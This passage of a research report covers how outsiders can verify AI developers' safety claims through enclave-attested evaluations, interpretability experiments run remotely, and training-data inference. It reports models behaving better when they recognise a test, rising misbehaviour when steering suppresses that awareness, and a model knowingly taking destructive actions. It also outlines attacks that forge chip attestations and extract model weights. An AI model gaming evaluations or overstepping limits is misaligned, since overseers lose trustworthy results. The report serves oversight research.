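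Most of that overhead comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected it to be as low as fivefold on GPUs with enclave support, and Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5% for the H100. With overhead below 5%, the extra computation is no longer a serious reason to refuse an attested evaluation.

Model size is a harder constraint. At two bytes per weight, a single H100 can hold at most 40 billion parameters, and Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. Models that large must run on many GPUs, and an eavesdropper could read data from the links between them unless the hardware encrypts those too. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues noted in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that the H100 had encryption hardware for confidential computing on one GPU but would probably need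 more for several. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation can encrypt the links (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Trask and colleagues list an evaluation spread over many machines as their next milestone. The 2024 pilot's report warns that larger clusters may leak information in new ways, for example through the timing of messages between GPUs.

### Attacks that extract the chip's secrets

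An attestation can be trusted only if the chip's signing key has stayed secret. Since 2025, researchers have published several ways to extract such keys or otherwise break into enclaves. Most of these attacks require physical access to the machine.

Three attacks on secure enclaves, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to DDR5, the type in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the TEE.fail team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron.

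TEE.fail exploits a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker can recognise repeats without decrypting anything. When the enclave signs something, it fills a table with values that the attacker can work out, then looks up entries in an order that depends on a secret number. The attacker records each entry's encrypted form, watches which entries the program fetches, and reconstructs the secret number, which is enough to calculate the signing key.

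The researchers could use a key from a fully updated Intel machine to sign reports for software running with no protection. They also presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, so that an AI workload outside any enclave passed Nvidia's checks. A developer with such a key could run any model and attach a valid-looking report that named another. It could also read an evaluator's prompts.

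The manufacturers do not plan to fix this on current hardware. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same scope reason for planning no mitigations, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on another physical attack. Nvidia acknowledged the issue, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic, partly because Intel discontinued, in part for performance reasons, an older design that resisted such attacks.

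*TEE Anchor* also notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack, since someone has to install the interposer by hand. This helps against outsiders, but in an evaluation the party with a motive to cheat may own the data centre. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclaves, explains that the security model treats the operator of the software as untrusted and the keeper of the hardware as trusted, although the cloud company is usually both. Research systems tend to make the same assumption. *PAL*M* (2026), which attests properties of large models on Intel and Nvidia hardware, leaves physical attacks out of scope.

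An evaluator can reduce the risk by choosing a data centre that the developer doesn't control. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in secure locations. Schnabl and colleagues propose repeating an audit on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that a cheat would have to break all of them to forge every report. But each additional enclave increases the risk of a leak, since breaking any one of them could expose the weights or prompts.

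Physical security doesn't stop every attack. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers used a flaw in how the firmware is decrypted to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then read out the secret seed from which its attestation keys are derived. An evaluator should therefore check which generation of processor signed a report as well as whether the signature is valid.

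### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. It lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. In an evaluation, the developer would publish a commitment to the weights, such as a hash, which fixes them without disclosing them. The developer would then prove that weights matching the commitment produced a given set of answers.

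In a common type of proof, the developer turns each step of the model's computation into an equation and combines the equations into a claim that two polynomials are equal. The verifier can test this claim without redoing the computation by checking whether the polynomials agree at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree at most one million agree at no more than a million points, so if the verifier picks from 2¹²⁸ possible points, a false claim has about a 3 in 10³³ chance of passing. The developer has to commit to the polynomials before it learns the point, so it can't adjust them to agree there. It also adds random values to hide the weights.

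The obstacle is the amount of computation required. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token, so a test of 100,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁴. The developer has to run the model and then do further arithmetic to prove that it ran correctly. The proofs also work with whole numbers, whereas neural networks normally compute with rounded decimals, so the developer has to convert the model first, which can change its answers slightly. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave was about 100 times slower than a GPU, and they describe a method that South and colleagues published in 2024 as orders of magnitude slower still.

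Zero-knowledge proofs also don't make a test double-blind, because the developer has to run the model on the evaluator's prompts to produce the proof and therefore sees them. The proofs might be more useful for settling a dispute about a few answers. The developer could show that the committed weights produced those answers, and would have to prove the computation for only a few thousand tokens.

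### Linking the tested model to the deployed one

An attested evaluation applies to whatever weights the developer uploaded. The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe doesn't compare those weights with the ones behind Google's public API. The chip's measurements don't identify the weights by themselves, because they cover the software that loads at the start, and the weights are loaded afterwards. The evaluation program has to hash the weights and include the hash in the signed report.

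Schnabl and colleagues designed a protocol that does this and extends it to ordinary use. After the audit, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. The developer then serves the model to the public from enclaves too, each of which checks the hash of the weights it receives against the published record and stops if they differ. Every answer comes with a signed report that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. An answer from a substitute model would have no valid report, so the user could notice the first such answer. The statistical tests described earlier need many samples and can miss a substitute that handles only some requests.

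Running the whole service in enclaves demands a lot of work from a developer, but publishing hashes takes almost no effort. If a developer claims that its model gave two dangerous answers across 10,000 prompts, each published hash would let outsiders check a different part of that claim.

| What the parties hash | What outsiders could check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whether two reports concern exactly the same model | How much a model with a different hash differs in behaviour |
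| Code, including the system prompt, filters and settings | Whether the test used the safeguards that the safety case describes | Whether those safeguards work |
| Prompts, before the test | Whether the evaluator changed the test after seeing the results | Whether the prompts are a good test |
| Full transcripts | Whether anyone edited the answers later | Whether there were other runs |

The hash of the code matters because the same weights can be deployed with very different safeguards, as in Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Someone who suspects that a test contains a certain short question could hash that question and check whether it matches the hash of the prompts. To prevent this, the evaluator should add a long random number to the prompts before hashing them, and reveal the number only if it later reveals the prompts.

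A hash of the weights also changes completely when a developer compresses the model to save money, even if the model's behaviour hardly changes. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by compressing the model inside an enclave, which signs a record that the small version came from the large one. That record doesn't show that the two behave alike. Their compressed Llama scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. A developer that audits a compressed model and deploys the full one would still have to show that the audit result carries over.

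These hashes would not reveal that a developer had dropped unfavourable runs. The enclave could enter each run in a public log before it starts, so that abandoned runs would show up. The developer could still try the evaluation outside the enclave first, but not with prompts it has never seen. Unused prompts like those in the Gemini test therefore help to authenticate a result as well as to prevent contamination.

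A developer could also publish the hash of one model and serve another. An outsider could check for this by sending ordinary queries to the public API, replaying them in an enclave that holds the hashed weights, and comparing the answers. If a replay always exposed a substituted model, 300 randomly chosen queries would give a 95% chance of catching one that wrote 1% of the answers. The replay has to reproduce the original answer exactly, so the developer would need to make its system deterministic and disclose the random numbers it used for sampling. The check would still cover only the public service, while the deployment claim concerns what models do inside the company, where staff may use versions that the public never gets.

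### Authentic results can still mislead

Attestation can show that a particular safeguard ran, which helps someone assess a claim about monitoring, but it doesn't show that the safeguard works. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails, programs that screen an AI agent's inputs and outputs. They ran a guardrail inside an enclave that signs a report for each response. When they tampered with the guardrail's code, the report and the response, the checks detected all 210 attempts. Signing a report took about a tenth of a second, and running inside the enclave slowed the guardrails and responses by 25% to 38%.

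The proof would have been just as valid for a poor guardrail. Llama Guard 3, the content filter that Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54% of unsafe material in their test, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. The guardrail's code also has to be public so that users can check its hash, and a dishonest developer can study that code for ways around the filter. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

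An attested benchmark score has the same weakness. Keeping the AILuminate prompts secret stops a model from memorising them, but the model may still recognise a blunt request for help with a weapon as a test. If it refuses every prompt, the score may be authentic but a poor guide to how the model would respond to a patient attacker who disguises the request. Someone has to read the prompts to judge whether they resemble real attacks, but the secrecy that protects the score also limits who can do so. MLCommons had its suppliers write the prompts under strict non-disclosure terms and didn't share them broadly even within its own working groups.

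## Checking interpretability findings by running code on the developer's machines

A model may behave well in an attested test only because it recognises the test, so developers increasingly look inside their models for signs of this recognition. Outsiders can't check the findings from the model's answers alone, and a developer's account of its model's internals could be as selective as the explanations in the bouncer problem. Outsiders can test the findings directly by running their own code on the developer's machines.

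### The parts of an interpretability finding

Suppose a developer reports that its model has an internal "this is a test" signal, which is a direction in the activations of one layer. The developer claims that the signal appears in tests, that it predicts when the model will behave unusually well, that suppressing it makes the model behave as it would in real use, and that no other part of the model represents whether it is being tested. Any of these claims could be false even if the others were true, and each needs a different experiment.

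| Part of the finding | What the outsider runs | What must come back |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern exists | A probe on activations from new prompts, and the same probe trained on shuffled labels | Two accuracy figures |
| It predicts a behaviour | The developer's probe, unchanged, on situations the developer hasn't seen | Error rates |
| Changing it changes the behaviour | The same scenarios with the pattern suppressed, with unrelated patterns suppressed, and with no change | How often the behaviour occurs in each condition |
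| Nothing important was missed | New searches after removing the pattern, and searches of models with planted flaws | Whether the behaviour or the signal survives, and how often the searches succeed |

Only a linear probe's accuracy on new examples counts as evidence, because a pattern that fits the developer's own examples is easy to find. A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight and adds up the results. In a layer with 8,000 activations, it has 8,000 weights to adjust. If it is fitted to only 1,000 examples, it can almost always separate them perfectly by label, even if the labels are random.

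*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could tell real evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, and classified current safety evaluations as tests. This suggests that the model represents the difference. But the probes might instead be responding to something that usually accompanies tests, such as tidy formatting. An outsider could check this by writing untidy tests and tidy ordinary requests and running the probes on them.

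Researchers use steering to test whether a pattern affects behaviour. If *h* is the list of activations at a layer and *v* is the pattern's direction, the server replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* and lets the model continue. A positive α strengthens the pattern and a negative one suppresses it. Any large change to the activations can disrupt the model's behaviour, so outside researchers also need results from adding unrelated vectors of the same length for comparison.

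Experiments can refute a developer's claim to have missed nothing, but they can't confirm it. If the model still behaves differently in tests after the server removes the pattern, or if a newly trained probe can still recognise tests, something else in the model carries the information that it is being tested. Developers may not want to claim that they missed nothing. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that it now prioritises research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

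### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers already run experiments remotely on open-weight models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a programming library, NNsight, and a service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large models loaded on shared machines. One of their examples makes a model reverse the meaning of its answer:

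1. The researcher chooses the prompt "The truth is the" and writes a few lines of code that set three neurons in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B to the value 10.
2. NNsight doesn't run the code straight away. It records an intervention graph, which lists the values to read from the model, the calculations to do with them and the places to write the results back.
3. NNsight sends the graph to the server as a text file.
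4. The server runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the right points in the computation. If the model is spread over several machines, each machine gets the whole graph and applies it to its own slice of the weights.
5. The server returns only the values that the researcher marked with the command `.save()`. In this case that is the model's output, in which a word like "lie" has replaced "truth".

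The researcher can also put the analysis into the graph, so that the server calculates an error rate and returns one number instead of millions of activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues did this for speed. An older system, Petals, had to send activations to the researcher's computer and back for every intervention, and was much slower. For a developer with secret weights, running the analysis on the server would also limit how much data about the model leaves the developer's machines.

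An intervention graph is easier to review than an ordinary program because it consists of known operations on arrays of numbers. A developer could reject a graph that reads the weights or saves too much data. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon runs arbitrary code. That may be acceptable for a company's own staff, but it is harder to justify for outside researchers.

NDIF doesn't host closed models such as Claude or GPT-4. The paper argues that companies could adopt the system without giving up their secrets, but they would have to limit which values users can save and hide the model's architecture. NDIF lets users save any value, which does no harm when the weights are already public. Users also download a copy of the model's architecture without its weights, and developers of closed models usually keep that architecture secret. *Double Blind Evals* lists remote-execution tools that hide the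 architecture as part of the next milestone for enclave evaluations. Such a tool might let a researcher ask for "the layer two thirds of the way through" without learning how many layers the model has.

### Testing a deception probe without seeing the activations

Suppose a developer claims that a probe catches 95% of its model's deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The probe gives each answer a score based on the activations at one layer and flags any answer that scores above a threshold. An outsider could test the claim like this:

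1. The developer publishes a hash of the probe's weights, layer and threshold, so that it can't adjust them later.
2. The outsider writes prompts unlike those in the developer's report, such as negotiations in which telling the truth would lose the model a sale, and collects the answers through an API.
3. The outsider picks out 500 deceptive answers and 500 honest ones without seeing any scores. They have to check what the model knew, because an honest mistake isn't a lie.
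4. The server runs the model over the 1,000 conversations, applies the probe and compares its verdicts with the labels.
5. The server returns two counts. Say the probe caught 430 of the 500 deceptive answers and flagged five of the honest ones.

The probe's catch rate was 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 89%, so the claimed catch rate of 95% is too high for conversations like these. The false-alarm rate was 1%, as claimed, but that estimate is based on only five false alarms, and the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.3%.

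Each count is a whole number from 0 to 500, which takes about nine bits to write down, so the outsider has refuted the claim with 18 bits of output. They don't know which lies the probe missed, but they could ask for separate counts for different kinds of lie. If the probe caught 245 of 250 lies told in role-play but only 185 of 250 told in negotiations, they would see that it misses more lies in negotiations, and the server would have returned only a few more bits.

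A dishonest developer that has the labels could invent the counts. The outsider could keep the labels private and ask for a yes or no on every conversation, which takes 1,000 bits. This gives limited protection, because the developer can read the conversations and label them itself. Attestation would give stronger protection.

The computation is quick, even for very large models. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes an interpretability library from AISI, reports that testing three lie-detection probes on 371 samples took just under two minutes on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and less than four and a half minutes on the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5. The library supports only a small range of techniques so far, all of which work on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. That is enough for most probes and for steering.

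### How outputs reveal the weights

A developer can't safely return every number an outsider might want, because some outputs reveal weights. Before choosing each token, a language model multiplies its last activations by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the model has 8,000 activations and 100,000 tokens, each list of scores has 100,000 entries, but the lists can vary in only 8,000 independent ways. Someone who collects 10,000 complete lists can count the independent ones to learn the model's width of 8,000. They can also reconstruct the table of weights, up to a change of coordinates.

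*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can extract part of a model's weights through a commercial API. For less than $20, the attack recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to make the attack harder. Restrictions like these protect against attacks by the public, but they also remove the signals that an evaluator with grey-box access asks for.

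Activations reveal more, because an outsider can use them to solve for the weights. Much of a model consists of steps that multiply a list of activations by a table of weights to get the next list. If an outsider saves the lists before and after such a step, each token gives one equation for each column of the table. With 8,000 activations going in, 8,000 tokens with linearly independent inputs are enough to solve for the whole table, apart from rounding errors. That is only about 6,000 words of English text. Some gradients give weights directly, since the gradient of a token's score with respect to the activations entering the final table is that table's list of weights for the token.

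Some interpretability methods also need a lot of data. According to Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, the company's first analysis of Kimi K2 Thinking used the activations of one layer for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about one terabyte at one byte each, so exporting the activations would mean moving far more data than exporting the weights. An outsider who wants to train a sparse autoencoder on a closed model would have to send the training code to the developer and leave the activations there.

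Hurel and colleagues base their security controls on principles that include data minimisation and time-limited access. For a remote experiment, data minimisation means returning the smallest result that answers the question. This works well for the deception-probe test but not for exploratory research, because a researcher who is still looking for a pattern can't say in advance which few numbers will matter.

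### The glass-box design

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes an architecture for giving outsiders deep access to a model without giving them its weights, which it calls "de facto glass-box" evaluation. This kind of evaluation is meant for safety properties that black-box tests can't reliably detect, such as suppressed abilities, covert mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that training failed to remove.

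In one proposal, the model runs inside confidential-computing hardware. Evaluators use a standard instrumentation interface, which provides analytical signals but not the raw weights. Every result goes through a controlled exit that limits how much an evaluator could extract. The proposal includes three deployment arrangements that divide trust between the parties differently, so a developer who rejects one might accept another.

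Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has worked on an architecture with the same main elements. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how an evaluator could use it to record activations, steer the model, calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and see which of the model's "experts" handled each token. Experts are sub-networks, and many large models use only a few of them at a time.

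The simplest way to limit extraction of the weights is to cap how much output can leave the developer's machines. A trillion weights compressed to four bits each take up about 500 gigabytes. With a cap of one megabyte a day, an attacker would need more than 1,300 years to copy them, even if every bit of output secretly carried part of the weights.

The same limit does little to protect small secrets. The number of layers in a model fits in one byte. A steering direction with 8,000 numbers is about 16 kilobytes, so an evaluator could take out dozens in a day, and one of them might weaken the model's refusals. A developer therefore has to control what leaves as well as how much, and someone has to review both the code and the results.

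According to the ICML proposal, the confidential-computing hardware is ready for production, but the instrumentation interface still has to be built and tested. The proposal recommends a pilot facility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place, and the missing interface is an example of it.

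Pour Demain has at least shown that interpretability tools can run on a large model inside an enclave. It used eight GPUs to run AISI's interpretability library on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave platform, put the overhead at 33% to 38%.

That figure covers only the slowdown from the enclave. The interpretability library also slows the run. A GPU normally saves time by replaying a recorded sequence of operations for each token, but the library has to switch this off to copy out activations. In one test, a run took 0.445 seconds with ordinary software and no enclave, 1.567 seconds with the library, and 2.168 seconds with both the library and the enclave. The full setup took nearly five times as long as the ordinary run, mostly because of the library. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design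 could keep the recordings for layers that nobody is examining. Even without that change, a fivefold slowdown matters little for a test that would otherwise take minutes.

### Replication on open-weight models

Outsiders can avoid the leakage problem by testing a developer's method on a model whose weights are public. They can save any activation, change any layer and publish everything.

Developers have made this easier by releasing some of their tools. Anthropic has released the training code for its natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into readable text, along with trained versions for popular open models. It reports that AI auditors using these tools did better than its baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without that model's training data. Another tool, the J++ lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway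 through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, link to the code, the fitted lenses and a demonstration on an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. They ask readers to treat the work like results shared at a lab meeting. The lens filters out words that look spurious, so an outsider might first check whether the filter removes anything that matters.

Model size limits interpretability research less than it used to. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Researchers can now run probes on open trillion-parameter models in minutes.

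Replicating a method on open models can show whether it is reliable in general and can refute general claims about it, but it can't confirm a finding about a particular closed model. Each model has its own internal coordinates, so a direction that represents "this is a test" in Claude is meaningless in GLM-5. Even if the same procedure finds such a direction in ten open models, an outsider doesn't know whether the developer applied it properly to its own model, or whether that model's training made it an exception. Checking the developer's result therefore requires remote execution.

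### Steering during alignment tests

Developers now use interpretability in safety assessments as well as in research. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed internal representations related to evaluation awareness and ran alignment tests on the modified models. According to Apollo Research, certain forms of misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common. If the suppression worked as intended, the ordinary tests had made the models look better aligned than they were.

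Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic used a snapshot from late in the model's training, so an outsider would want to check that the features mean the same thing in the released model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its interpretability analyses indicated the model knew at the time that these actions were transgressive.

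There is some evidence that steering against evaluation awareness can work. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model that researchers trained to recognise evaluations. Some of its training documents described it as using Python type hints (notes in code about kinds of data) during evaluation but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector made the model act as if it were deployed, even during an evaluation. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, they knew what the model should do when it believed it was deployed, which nobody knows for Mythos Preview.

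An attempt by AISI researchers to reproduce Anthropic's method raises a more serious doubt. They steered the open-weight GLM-5 in a scenario that tempts a model into blackmail. For comparison, they also used control vectors made from pairs of texts unrelated to alignment. According to a summary by gentic.news, these could change the model's behaviour as much as the vectors for evaluation awareness did.

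Suppose a model blackmails someone in 10% of runs without steering and in 25% when the developer suppresses evaluation awareness. The increase could mean that the model had been behaving well because it suspected a test. But if unrelated vectors also raise the rate to 25%, the increase may come from disturbing the model, and the experiment provides little evidence about evaluation awareness. The GLM-5 result doesn't prove that this happened with Mythos Preview, but it means a safety case shouldn't rely on steering results without reporting the effects of many control vectors.

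Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The company wants them because models' written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on for monitoring. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains the Google DeepMind interpretability team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical safety problems.

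Outsiders can already test the methods behind several of these findings on open models, but they would need the developer's help to rerun the original experiments.

| Anthropic's finding | What outsiders can do now | What they would need to rerun it |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour rose somewhat when steering suppressed evaluation awareness (Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview) | Steer open models, with control vectors | A steerable version of the model, with controls |
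| Translated activations showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time when the model hadn't mentioned it | Run the released translators on open models | The developer's translator, run on the outsider's transcripts, with a count returned |
| Mythos 5 knew that some of its actions were transgressive | Train probes or sparse autoencoders on open models | The relevant internal signals, measured on the outsider's scenarios |

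The 16% figure comes from Apollo Research's summary of Anthropic's work. Such a count also depends on whether the translations are accurate. An outsider could test this by including transcripts whose contents they control, such as a story that mentions a test but gives the model no reason to think it is being tested. They could then check how often the translator wrongly reports that the model suspects a test.

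Apollo Research proposes a steerable endpoint, an API with an equivalent setting that would let outside evaluators steer a model too. More generally, it argues that outside evaluators should get any kind of access that the developer's own evaluations relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. It interprets the EU Code of Practice as already including activations and gradients, where appropriate, in adequate access for in-house evaluators.

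A steerable endpoint would expose much less than most white-box access, because the outsider would send scenarios and read ordinary answers without seeing the steering vector or any activations. The developer could include 20 control vectors and give all 21 settings random labels. The outsider would measure how often the model misbehaves under each setting before learning which one suppresses evaluation awareness. If all the vectors were equally disruptive, the real one would produce the most misbehavior by luck one time in 21, or about 5%. The developer would have to publish a hash of the label list before the test, so that it couldn't pick the most convenient setting afterwards.

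## Checking claims about training data

In a safety case, a developer might claim that it trained its model on examples of refusing dangerous requests, that it kept instructions for making pathogens out of the training data, and that no training task rewarded the model for disabling oversight. An outsider can confirm that the developer used certain data by finding one convincing trace of it, but confirming that the developer left certain data out requires accounting for everything the model learned from. To check a claim about rewards, the outsider needs to know both the training tasks and how the developer scored the model's attempts, because the same coding task can reward an honest solution under one scoring rule and a faked test result under another.

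### Membership inference

In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied membership inference, which they carried out by using queries alone to decide whether a particular record was in a model's training data. With a language model, the tester usually looks at log-probabilities, because training on a text raises the probability that the model assigns to it. But a model also assigns high probabilities to clichés in texts it wasn't trained on, so a high probability alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data.

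In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how strong a trace one document leaves in a model. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and the order in which it was used. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chose one from each pair at random, and repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training with the chosen documents inserted. The institute's own run, which used the same data without the insertions, was an almost ideal comparison.

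Among new documents that the model saw once, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85% of pairs. This evidence is too weak to justify accusing a developer over a single document. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the main method caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If one candidate in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of flagged documents would be false alarms. The best variant, which set a separate threshold for each type of document, caught 31%. Detection also improved with repetition. The main method caught 79% of scientific papers that the model saw eight times, though this figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

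Combining weak traces across a collection makes the insertions easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect them 80% of the time. If the comparison were a checkpoint from before this stage of training, which is closer to what a developer might offer an evaluator, the test would need 87 pairs.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for detecting whether a document was in a model's training data, using OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. On average, the best method ranked a seen document above an unseen one 68% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. The best method that used no comparison model scored only 57%. The researchers had matched the seen and unseen documents on features such as date and vocabulary. When they deliberately mismatched them, scores moved by up to 42 percentage points, so a tester who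 chooses the documents carelessly may be measuring mostly the mismatch.

### Benchmark contamination and the order of questions

Outsiders can also test for contamination, meaning that a model trained on a benchmark's questions. Benchmarks offer an extra clue, because their questions normally appear online in a fixed order. If that order is random, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer it. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, built a test on this idea:

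1. Get the model's log-probability for the whole file in its published order.
2. Shuffle the questions 99 times and get the log-probability of each shuffled version.
3. Rank all 100 versions. If the published order comes first, luck alone would do that 1% of the time.

Their faster version splits the file into pieces, compares each piece's published order with the average of its shuffles, and combines the results.

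To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with ten benchmark files mixed into its data. The test detected all seven files that appeared at least ten times and missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, it began to detect files at around four copies. The researchers also tested five existing models. Mistral 7B preferred the published order of one set of science questions so strongly that the result would occur by chance only once in 1,000 tests. But they had run more than 30 tests, so even this result is borderline.

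The test needs log-probabilities. It also detects only training on the original file, so a developer that shuffled or reworded the questions before training on them would probably pass.

### The missing comparison set

Before using a test to accuse a developer of training on a particular text, people need to know how often the test wrongly flags models that weren't trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can measure this rate for a large commercial model. Measuring it would require training more models the same way but without the disputed text, and outsiders have neither the full training data nor the money to do that.

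Testers have compared disputed articles with articles published after the training data ends, but the later articles mention later events, and the model may assign them lower probabilities for that reason alone. Testers have also compared articles from just before and just after the cutoff date. These are more alike, but they cover only a narrow period, and the official cutoff date may be wrong.

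An author can also compare the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and to unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes the rest of the internet. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the rejected names, because it would have trained on reviews and fan pages.

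Random strings avoid this problem. Suppose the owner of a dangerous dataset hides a random nine-digit number in it, where only a data crawler would pick it up. Nobody writes about the number, so all the other nine-digit numbers make a fair comparison set. If the hidden number is among the 10,000 that the model rates most likely, the chance of a false accusation is at most 10,000 in a billion, or 0.001%. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) uses planted strings in a similar way, with matched control queries. Zhang and colleagues also accept two other kinds of evidence: watermarks in a text's choice of words, and verbatim reproduction of a long passage by the model. The same reasoning applies to Oren's test if the benchmark's creators shuffled the questions themselves.

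Strings and watermarks have to be in place before the developer collects the data, so researchers later looked for ways to test unmarked texts. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, first showed how easily such tests go wrong. They randomly divided one blogger's posts, fine-tuned a model on some of them, and ran a standard test on the rest to check whether the model had trained on them as a collection. The test wrongly indicated that it had.

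Their solution is to generate imitations of the disputed texts and train two classifiers to tell the real texts from the imitations. One classifier uses only the text, while the other also uses signals from the suspect model, such as its probabilities. If the second classifier does better, that counts as evidence that the model trained on the real texts. This corrects for differences in style, but it doesn't seem to solve the Harry Potter problem, since a model that had trained only on fan pages might also give the real text a higher probability than an imitation.

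*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) tries to limit the share of false identifications across a whole set of texts instead of testing each text alone. *Excess Separability* (2026) says that testing sets is much easier than testing single items, and attributes much of the reported success on single items to how researchers built their comparison sets. But tests on sets also need a fair comparison. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that their model had never seen with unseen forum posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

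### Why absence is harder to show

If these tests find nothing, the developer may not have used the data, or the model may have been trained on it too few times to leave a clear trace. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a model was trained on a certain document once. Banaei and colleagues' main method misses 96% of such documents, so a negative result lowers that estimate only to about 49%.

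Absence is also harder to define than presence. A developer could remove every paper on a pathogen but leave in a translation of one, a forum thread that explains the same method, or text written by an earlier model that had trained on the papers. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the model's average log-probability per token rose by 0.042 on scientific papers it had never seen, probably because it had trained on many similar papers. Training on a paper itself added only another 0.023.

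To confirm that something is absent from the training data, an outside researcher needs a way to search the data and some assurance that it is complete. Checking a claim about what training rewarded requires more evidence. A model that disables oversight in a test may have learned to do so from a badly scored task or from stories about rebellious machines, and the researcher can't tell which from the model's answers alone.

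### Apollo's training-run assessments

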